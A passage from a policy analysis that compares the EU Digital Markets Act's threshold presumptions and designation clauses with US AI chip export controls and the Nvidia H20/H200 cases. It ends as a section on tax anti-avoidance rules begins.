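The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, applies to large online platforms rather than AI models, but it has the same three parts as the AI Act's rules on systemic risk: a presumption based on numerical thresholds, a procedure for rebutting it, and a power for the European Commission to designate companies that fall below the thresholds. The AI Act's rebuttal clause repeats some of the DMA's wording. The Commission has been using both of the DMA's catch-all clauses, the rebuttal procedure and the designation power, since 2023, and one company has gone to court over a refusal to exempt it. The DMA therefore has a record in practice that the AI Act still lacks.

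The DMA aims to keep digital markets open to competitors and fair to the businesses that reach their customers through large platforms. It calls the companies it regulates gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, combine personal data from different services without the user's consent, or stop sellers from offering different prices elsewhere. These duties apply service by service. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn, but not for its search engine.

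### The numbers and the requirements behind them

Article 3 sets three requirements for being a gatekeeper, none of which contains a number. It then attaches a numerical presumption to each.

| Requirement | The law presumes it if the company has |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
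| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company needs to meet only one of the two financial thresholds, but it must meet both user thresholds. A company worth €80 billion whose service has 60 million end users and 9,000 business users is outside the presumption because it has too few business users.

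A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the duties begin six months after designation.

The releasing clause, Article 3(5), lets the company argue with its notification that, exceptionally, its service does not meet the three requirements because of the circumstances in which it operates. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them immediately. If they do, it may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. The company carries the burden of proof throughout, and the Commission must designate it if it has not made a convincing case for release by the end of the investigation.

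A company under investigation has no duties for that service until the Commission designates it. An argument strong enough to start an investigation therefore delays the duties by several months even if it fails, which is a good reason to set a high bar for starting one. The AI Act's duties continue during a rebuttal, so it has a weaker case for an equally high bar.

Under the extending clause, Article 3(8), the Commission must designate any company that meets the three requirements but not all the numerical thresholds. It considers factors such as the company's size, user numbers, data advantages, and how hard it is for users to switch services, along with foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. The Commission aims to complete these investigations within 12 months. If the company does not yet have an entrenched position but soon will, the Commission can impose only the duties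 needed to stop it from gaining that position unfairly. The AI Act has no such intermediate option.

Article 13 prohibits companies from splitting their services to get below the numerical thresholds. If a company divides a messaging service with 60 million monthly users into two apps with 30 million each to circumvent the thresholds, it breaks the law, and the Commission can still designate it under the ordinary procedure for companies that meet them. The Commission can also demand information when it suspects such a split. But the prohibition covers only dividing a service, so the Commission would have to use the extending clause to designate a company that stops accepting new users at 44 million.

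### Releases from the presumption

In September 2023, the Commission designated six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) as gatekeepers for 22 services. It did not designate Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com or Samsung's web browser, although all three met the numerical thresholds. Samsung had no other service above the thresholds, so it avoided gatekeeper status. The Commission investigated four more services, Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising business, and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them. Seven of these 29 services, about a quarter, therefore avoided the Act's duties through a clause meant for exceptional cases.

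The user thresholds caught services that did not look much like gateways, such as Bing and Edge. So many people in the EU use search engines and browsers that even a minor one can have 45 million users. According to Microsoft's data, which the General Court (2024) later summarised in ByteDance's case, Bing had only 3.6 percent of overall search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and Edge had 5.8 percent of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome.

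Email runs on open standards, so a shop can write to a Gmail user from an account with any provider, without Google's permission. Gmail can therefore have a very large number of users without controlling businesses' access to them. The Commission accepted that neither Gmail nor Outlook.com was an important gateway, despite their size.

The Commission released these email services and Samsung's browser without opening market investigations, although Article 3(5) mentions only rejecting a company's arguments or opening an investigation. Under its decisions, arguments that manifestly called the presumption into question justified an investigation, while arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a service did not meet the requirements justified immediate release. This saves work in easy cases, but the stricter test for immediate release is not in the article.

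Later decisions continued the pattern. In May 2024, the Commission declined to designate the advertising services of X and TikTok but opened an investigation into X's social network. That October, it decided not to designate the network either, because businesses did not depend on it enough. In early 2026, it also declined to designate Apple's maps and advertising services, which had limited use in the EU compared with their rivals.

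Competitors can also challenge a release. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, asked the General Court in 2024 to annul the decision on Edge. It could do so partly because the DMA requires the Commission to publish its designation decisions, except for confidential material.

### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, which owned TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption and failed. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. In its notification of 3 July 2023, ByteDance argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform rather than a social network and had not met the user numbers for long enough. It added that, even if those arguments failed, the presumptions did not fit its circumstances. The Commission rejected these arguments on 5 September without opening an investigation.

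ByteDance challenged the decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court, that November. According to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, the court refused interim measures in February 2024 but agreed to hear the case quickly because the legal questions were new and the sector needed certainty. It dismissed the challenge on 17 July 2024. By then, ByteDance no longer disputed that TikTok was a social network or that it met the numerical thresholds, so most of the judgment concerns what a company must show to rebut the presumption.

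The General Court inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard of proof is high. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. ByteDance had argued that raising doubts should be enough to start an investigation, but the court disagreed. It also indicated that the Commission would go too far by requiring conclusive evidence at that stage. Since Article 52 of the AI Act lacks the word "manifestly", this reasoning only partly supports the Commission's use of the same standard for AI models.

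The court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use. Arguments need not contain figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumptions. The DMA's recitals exclude arguments about market definition or the efficiencies of a company's conduct, but the court held that their list of acceptable evidence is not exhaustive. For the entrenched position, the list mentions only how many years the company met the thresholds. If nothing else counted, a company that had met them for three years could never rebut the presumption.

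ByteDance partly succeeded on only one issue, its impact on the EU market. Its EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold, but it met the alternative threshold for market value. The Commission had called the turnover irrelevant. The court found this was a legal error, because low turnover, combined with other evidence, might show that a valuable company was unlikely to earn much from its EU users. The error did not change the outcome, because the court found none of ByteDance's other evidence on this issue convincing. For example, ByteDance had argued that most of its value came from China, but had not shown why it could not use that wealth to strengthen TikTok in Europe.

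ByteDance relied heavily on multi-homing, the use of several competing services in parallel, to argue that TikTok was not an important gateway. According to its data, about 82 percent of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77 percent used Facebook, while only 48 percent of Instagram's users and 38 percent of Facebook's used TikTok. The court replied that most people who use any of the large social networks use several, so if multi-homing were decisive, hardly any social network could be a gateway. The figures also did not show how much time people spent on each service. And a business that wanted to reach users on TikTok still needed a TikTok account, even if it had accounts elsewhere.

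ByteDance also said that it lacked an ecosystem of connected services like Meta's or Alphabet's. The court held that ByteDance had not proved this, although as the provider it was best placed to describe how its services fitted together. In any case, TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, which suggested that it did not need such an ecosystem. Its size also distinguished it from Bing and Edge, which ByteDance had offered as comparisons but which were a small fraction of the size of their leading rivals. ByteDance further argued that TikTok was only a challenger. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU* reports that the court accepted this for 2018 but found that TikTok had since consolidated its position, even as Meta and Alphabet launched competing services.

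In court, ByteDance offered new figures showing that TikTok had only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine platforms. The court refused to consider them because ByteDance had not given them to the Commission. It said that the DMA depends on quick decisions, so companies must submit their evidence with the notification. It also held that the comparison was wrong because some of the platforms were not social networks.

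TikTok had to comply from March 2024, six months after designation and four months before the General Court ruled. ByteDance appealed that ruling to the EU's Court of Justice, which can review it only on points of law.

### Designation below the numbers

The Commission first used the extending clause for iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. It opened the investigation in September 2023 and designated iPadOS just under eight months later, on 29 April 2024. iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users but slightly fewer than the required 45 million end users. The Commission expected the number of end users to rise, and found that they were locked in and that app developers could not easily ignore such an attractive group. This was about as easy a case as the extending clause is likely to produce, because Apple was already a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system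 and iPadOS only narrowly missed the presumption.

The DMA has covered cloud computing services from the start, but its numerical presumption did not catch any. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, a note on the Commission's 2026 review of the law, reports that many respondents were disappointed by the absence of cloud gatekeepers. The user thresholds suit services that large numbers of consumers use directly, but cloud providers rent computing power mainly to businesses, so someone who watches a film or checks a bank balance may depend on Amazon's servers without being Amazon's customer.

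On 18 November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains why the Commission provisionally favoured designating both as gatekeepers. They were the two largest cloud services in the EU and had been leaders for many years. Their capacity and investment seemed to have outpaced their competitors', and customers faced high switching costs. The Commission added that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers chose a cloud provider. It treated the companies' existing gatekeeper status for other services as evidence of their impact on the EU market.

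Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports that Amazon said the burden of the DMA could undermine Europe's competitiveness, while Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growing importance of Google Cloud. Microsoft has an interest in seeing a rival placed under the same rules, but its complaint identifies a real weakness of the extending clause. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* gives global market shares of 28 percent for AWS, 21 percent for Azure and 14 percent for Google Cloud. A regulator could reasonably stop after the second company, particularly if Google's position in the EU is weaker, but the law sets no numerical cutoff that requires it to stop there.

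The Commission issued its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026, a little over seven months after it opened the investigations and later than its six-month target. In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that final decisions were planned for the following month. On 30 November, CNA still described them as due in the coming weeks. The Commission had therefore missed its 12-month target, which under the DMA it only has to "endeavour" to meet. Companies have six months to comply after a final decision, so the duties could not begin until about a year and a half after the investigations opened.

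| Service | Met the numbers? | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Yes | Released, September 2023 | About two months from notification |
| TikTok | Yes | Designated, September 2023 | About two months from notification |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft's advertising | Yes | Released, February 2024 | About five months of investigation |
| X's social network | Yes | Released, October 2024 | About five months of investigation |
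| iPadOS | No | Designated, April 2024 | Just under eight months of investigation |
| AWS, Azure | No | Provisionally in favour of designation, June 2026 | Over 12 months of investigation, with no final decision by 30 November 2026 |

### Predictability and staying below the numbers

The DMA has been fairly predictable for companies above the thresholds. They know when they must notify, they usually learn the result within a few months, and they can see from published decisions which arguments work. A service has a good chance of release if it is tiny compared with the market leader or if businesses can easily bypass it. The General Court held that the Commission must examine each case individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions, but ByteDance could still base an argument on Microsoft's figures. By contrast, a developer refused release under the AI Act may not know whether anyone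 else has obtained it, or why.

Below the thresholds, predictability depends more on who the company is. The Commission has used or proposed to use the extending clause for three services, all belonging to companies that were already gatekeepers. No small company has been surprised by a designation, which weakens the complaint that an open-ended clause leaves everyone uncertain. But the clause has also not been tested on the task that matters most for AI, finding a company that nobody was watching.

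In these cases, the extending clause usefully corrected a poor measure, but they do not show that it defeats creative compliance. Apple did not keep iPadOS slightly below 45 million users to avoid the law, and the cloud services missed the thresholds because the thresholds suited them badly.

Disputes about evasion have mainly been about how to count services. Apple told the Commission in 2023 that Safari was three separate browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one browser because they served the same purpose, so it did not need to prove that Apple had split Safari to escape the law. A sensible definition of what counts as one service can therefore prevent some evasion without anyone having to invoke Article 13.

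Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods, shows how a company can lawfully fall below a threshold by changing its conduct. Meta asked the Commission to reconsider Marketplace's designation and took steps to limit its use by businesses. In April 2025, the Commission removed the designation because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The law should arguably allow this, since a service with few business users has less power over businesses. But a law intended to help business sellers also gave Meta a reason to exclude them, and those it excluded lost a way to reach customers.

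Platforms also have a strong commercial reason to grow past the user thresholds, because more users generally mean more revenue. AI developers, by contrast, want to use less training compute even without regulation, because it costs money. A developer that reaches the same capability with fewer operations may also avoid the AI Act's presumption. The scarcity of obvious threshold-dodging under the DMA is therefore weak evidence that AI developers won't dodge a compute threshold.

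### Where market power is a poor guide to capability

A gatekeeper's power comes from other people's dependence on it, so a platform with no users has none. An AI model, however, can be dangerous before its developer releases it, for example if someone steals it or if it breaks into other systems during testing. Bing's small share of searches was a good reason to exempt it from the DMA, but an AI model with a similarly small market share might be as useful to an attacker as the most popular one.

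The evidence also differs, because user numbers, turnover and market shares leave records that a regulator can demand and compare, while a model's abilities have to be found by testing. A poor test result may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough or lacked the right tools, and a developer that wants its model exempted from the AI Act has little reason to try hard. In ByteDance's case, the court could fairly expect the company to prove facts about its own services because it knew them best. An AI developer also knows its model best, but it may not know everything the model can do, and the regulator may not either.

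Regulators can safely wait for evidence under the DMA, but often cannot when regulating AI. The DMA's presumption of an entrenched position requires three years of user numbers, and AWS and Azure will probably still lead the cloud market after a long investigation. An AI developer may release several new models in that time. If it publishes a model's weights, designating it later can impose duties on it but cannot retrieve the copies. AI regulators could adopt the DMA's procedures, such as requiring evidence at notification and publishing decisions, much more easily than its timetable for designating services below the threshold.

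## US export controls on AI chips

The United States requires a licence to export powerful AI chips to China, and it defines "powerful" with published numerical thresholds. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, has twice made chips for Chinese customers that the thresholds did not cover. The government responded with new thresholds in 2023 and with an order about a particular chip in 2025. It then changed course, and by 2026 it was licensing a chip with almost seven times the processing performance of the one stopped by the 2025 order.

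The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for AI chips and decides on licences. It says it aims to keep advanced chips out of China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Exceeding the EU's threshold for training compute triggers duties, whereas exceeding the US chip thresholds triggers a need for permission. The bureau can therefore allow exports of a chip above the thresholds (a releasing clause) and require a licence for a chip below them (an extending clause), all without changing the thresholds.

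### The 2022 limits and the chips built around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied new controls to a chip only if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The bureau said it would refuse most licence applications for such chips.

The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Exporters had to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's brochure, excluding the inflated figures quoted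 for data containing many zeros.

Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training large models at the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Its score was therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but links of only 400 gigabytes a second.

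Nvidia adapted the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. The H800's score was 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia cut the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The rule also counted a chip's connection to its host computer, which adds 64 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 128 for the H800. The totals, 464 and 528, were still below the 600 threshold.

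The controls covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by changing whichever feature was easier to give up. Slower links hurt training, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can partly compensate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that let the chips keep calculating while data moved between them.

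### The 2023 limits and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the limit on interconnect speed and restricted chips that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around interconnect speed. Exceeding one limit was now enough for a chip to be restricted, so slowing the links no longer helped, and the A800 and H800 needed a licence because of their processing performance alone.

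The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the score "total processing performance" and defined it more carefully as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula counts each step as two operations, as manufacturers' brochures do, so the chips discussed here keep their earlier scores. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs.

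The bureau added density limits to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The H100 has a score of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. If Nvidia had split the design into four chips, each would have scored 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800. But each would still have had a density of 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92. Nvidia would have had to split the design into ten chips to get each one below 1,600, where the density limits stop applying.

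The 2023 limits put chips for data centres into two categories:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Higher |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Higher |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower |

Exporters needed a licence to send chips in the higher category to China, which the bureau would refuse by default. For the lower category, an exporter could notify the bureau and ship if officials raised no objection within 25 days. This let officials examine doubtful chips without running a full licensing procedure for each.

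Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both categories. Within weeks of the new rule, the trade press reported that the chip performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either way, its total processing performance is 2,368. If its die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) is the same size as the H100's, as analysts reported, its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9.

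The H20 was far below both limits for the higher category, but only 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the 2,400 line for the lower one. Because it scored more than 1,600, it also had to keep its density below 3.2, which it did by about 9 percent. To score above 2,400 and stay out of the lower category, it would have needed a density below 1.6, and so more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. That is well beyond the largest single die that factories normally make, so 2,400 was in practice the limit for a single-die chip.

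| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing performance | Density | Caught by 2022 limits? | Caught by 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The density limit made designing around the rule more expensive. Nvidia gave up only some interconnect speed with the A800 and H800, but the H20 used a full-size die to deliver 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. However, the rule no longer limited interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes a second. Neither set of limits covered memory speed, and the H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100.

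Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained model answers questions. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all of it in 17.5 milliseconds and so produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, while the H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds and can produce at most 48. The H20 was therefore faster for some work, even though it fell below every export-control threshold. The H100's much greater processing performance matters more when a chip serves many users at once.

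### End uses, end users and "is informed" letters

The bureau's rules also restrict chips according to who will use them and for what. The Entity List names companies and institutions that need special scrutiny, and exporters may need a licence to send them even ordinary goods. The 2022 rule tightened the controls on 28 Chinese entities already on the list, some because of their work on supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons.

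A separate rule restricts exports for particular purposes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go into a supercomputer in China. Under US export law, knowing this includes being aware of a high probability that it will happen. The rule covers many chips below the performance limits, including any in the catch-all category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. The H20 performs 37 times that many.

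Even this purpose-based control contains a numerical threshold. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within about 1,180 cubic metres. The H20 reportedly performs 44 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, so about 4,550 of them in one hall would count as a supercomputer. Large AI companies routinely build clusters of that size. But an exporter selling through distributors may not know where its chips will end up, and without that knowledge it does not need a licence.

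The bureau can remove that uncertainty by telling an exporter that it needs a licence. Lawyers call such orders "is informed" letters. Under the same supercomputer rule, the bureau may issue one when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will be used for, or diverted to, a restricted purpose. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration gives the notice or directs someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, a written version must follow within two working days.

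The bureau does not have to prove that anyone intends to misuse the chips, and the rule does not provide for a draft decision or a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual statutory routes for challenging a federal agency in court. By contrast, a provider designated under the EU's AI Act can challenge the designation in the EU courts. An exporter that has received no letter must still comply with the controls that depend on what it knows.

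These letters were part of the chip controls from the start. In August 2022, weeks before it published any limits, the government used one to require licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100. In October 2023, it used another to apply the new limits to Nvidia's data-centre chips immediately, while other exporters had about a month to prepare. Both letters covered roughly the same chips as the published rules and mainly made the controls take effect sooner. The H20 letter, however, controlled a chip that the published limits did not cover.

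### The H20 letter

Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government had informed it on 9 April 2025 of the new licence requirement. The requirement covered exports of the H20 to China and several other countries, and to companies based there or with a parent there. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China.

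The letter's new threshold combined a measure that the bureau had dropped in 2023 with one that its chip limits had never used. It used the H20 as the reference point, so another company could tell whether its chip was covered only by comparing it with Nvidia's. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had also confirmed restrictions on AMD's MI308 and on equivalent chips.

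Nvidia said it expected a charge of $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter, covering unsold H20s and purchase commitments, and H20 sales of $4.6 billion.

### Unpredictability and the officials' reply

Chip companies had complained about uncertainty well before this letter. The bureau received 43 responsive comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought only a few specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or restrict lawful trade to be safe. Another said the bureau itself had not seemed ready to explain it. Several asked for more consultation and longer notice.

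The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. It also argued that narrowly targeted controls can be more complex than broad ones, such as controls on a whole country, but do less damage to civilian trade. The 2022 rule had extended to items elsewhere on the control list that met or exceeded the new performance limits. Commenters objected that this "catch-all text" was burdensome and confusing, and in 2023 the bureau replaced it with nine named categories of goods. The bureau kept its power to send letters, which is much more open-ended than the text it replaced.

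The complaint is stronger when it concerns letters. Nvidia could calculate exactly where the H20 stood under the published limits, but it could not predict when an official would find the risk unacceptable. Constellation Research's *Nvidia to eat $5.5 billion in H20 inventory* used the case to illustrate how hard it is to operate when government policies "change almost daily". Chip design takes years and production orders are large, so a company that complies with every published limit can still be left with billions of dollars of stock it cannot sell as planned.

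Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had already warned companies at a defence conference in December 2023 against redesigning chips around a particular line. If a redesigned chip enabled China to do AI, she said, she would control it "the very next day". Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) says Nvidia explicitly designed the H20 line to comply with earlier restrictions.

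But a different administration acted on the warning, 16 months later rather than the next day. By then, Nvidia was bringing in more revenue from the H20 in a single quarter than it lost on the leftover stock. A company that expects a year or more of sales before the authority reacts may reasonably decide to design another chip to stay just within the threshold. The order cost Nvidia more than designation would cost an AI developer in the EU, who would only take on duties from the date of designation. But it probably still came too late to make the H20 a bad investment.

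The delay also made the warning less useful to companies as guidance. If officials had routinely controlled such chips within weeks, companies would have learned that meeting the published limits was not enough, and might have asked the bureau before committing to a design. After more than a year of open sales, Nvidia had some reason to think the H20 was acceptable.

### Licences for the H20 and H200

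After the order, US policy kept the H20 out of China for only a few months. In July 2025, three months after the letter became public, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences. In August, President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales in China. Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it.

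The bureau had used its discretion to stop exports of the H20, which was below the published limits. The government then used the same discretion to allow them, although neither the chip nor the limits had changed, on financial terms that were not in any rule. Those terms were legally doubtful because the US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and the 2018 Act prohibits fees for considering export licence applications. H20 sales remained small, largely because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

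In December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but larger and faster memory. Its score of 15,832 is 3.3 times the main limit and 6.7 times the H20's score. If the H20's memory and links made it too dangerous to sell in April, the H200 was a greater concern, because its memory is faster and its links are equally fast.

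According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the bureau formally replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips in January 2026. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use or reduce the supply available to those customers. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

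The rule did set new numerical limits, covering chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's specifications put the MI325X at about 20,900 and 6,000, so the limits fit the products that Trump had agreed to allow. The government appears to have chosen these limits to suit the chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had adapted its chips to the government's limits.

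The government also found a new way to collect its share. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, which allowed the government to charge a 25 percent tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A tax on chips entering the country may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports. If that was the purpose, the government was itself engaging in creative compliance.

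Officials used their discretion to relax the control on the H20 without changing the published numbers. For the H200, by contrast, the bureau published a rule with conditions that outsiders could read and criticise, but it left the thresholds for needing a licence unchanged. Someone who checked only those thresholds would have missed the shift from refusing nearly every application to approving hundreds of thousands of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

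Licensing records released by a House of Representatives committee in November 2026 show how the bureau used the new policy. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), the bureau had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips by 11 May. Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million, so the bureau approved about a quarter. This suggests some restraint in the case-by-case review, although the companies may have asked for more than they expected to get.

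Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the approvals allowed 150,000 chips to go to Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which were approved for a combined 122,000 chips, joined the list in June 2026, after the approvals. Judgment-based controls are supposed to be good at assessing end users, since a numerical threshold cannot distinguish a hospital from an arms maker. In Tencent's case, two departments judged the same company differently, and the Pentagon's view did not bind the bureau.

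The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed the staff making these judgments to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau says it handled the licences under the January rule with strict national security requirements. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and came with tight conditions.

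The records do not show how many chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even as more buyers obtained licences. Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October. Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Chinese policy thus also limited deliveries, so the low early numbers are weak evidence of whether the US conditions worked.

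On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. The day before, the administration had moved to restrict exports to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. In its 2023 rule, the bureau had already asked for comments on how to regulate such access. Chinese companies that could not import a chip therefore had three more years to rent one abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need for further curbs on sales of the older chips.

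Outsiders could follow only part of this as it happened. The bureau has said that the law generally requires it to withhold licensing information unless release is in the national interest, partly to protect companies' confidential business information. It said that it kept Congress informed of approvals and refusals. Reuters reported approvals for 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express. The House committee's records later added official figures for individual buyers, but the committee released them in November, six months after the last approvals they cover.

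## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax advisers have long designed transactions to meet the letter of the law, as Nvidia later did with chips under export limits. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), an extending clause that lets the tax authority or a court deny the tax benefit of a transaction that satisfies every specific rule but abuses those rules.

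The American case *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) is an early example of the idea. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If her company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it six days after creating it, which left her with the shares. Read literally, the statute treated this as a tax-free reorganisation. The Supreme Court accepted that each step was legally valid but ruled that she owed the tax anyway, because the new company had never done any business and the statute was meant for real reorganisations.

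### How a standard can keep rules simple

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, defends catch-all clauses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). On Kaplow's account, drafters need not write a rule for something people rarely do. In tax, however, once advisers discover that the law undertaxes a rare transaction, they sell it to clients and it stops being rare. Drafters who rely on rules alone must therefore cover transactions that nobody yet carries out, which makes their rules very complex.

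Suppose a tax code handles 990 kinds of transaction correctly and undertaxes ten obscure ones. If one person a year uses each of the ten and saves £10,000, ignoring them costs the government £100,000 a year. If 5,000 people a year start using one of them, that one costs £50 million a year. Adding an anti-avoidance standard to the rules gives people less reason to look for the ten, so drafters can leave them unfixed. The standard has less power than the overriding principles in Braithwaite's design, since the specific rules still decide ordinary cases.

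Weisbach's *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002) examines how far such a standard should reach. He would judge it by its economic effects rather than by taxpayers' motives. In his view, stopping one kind of avoidance is worthwhile if it raises revenue at less cost to the economy than alternatives such as higher tax rates.

His argument depends on legislatures limiting detailed rules once they have the standard, and the British record on this is mixed. Parliament adopted a GAAR in 2013 but kept writing detailed anti-avoidance law, including a 2017 charge on loans that employers had used to disguise pay. It also rewrote the GAAR's procedures in 2016, 2020 and 2021, but has not changed the wording of the central test.

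### The British test

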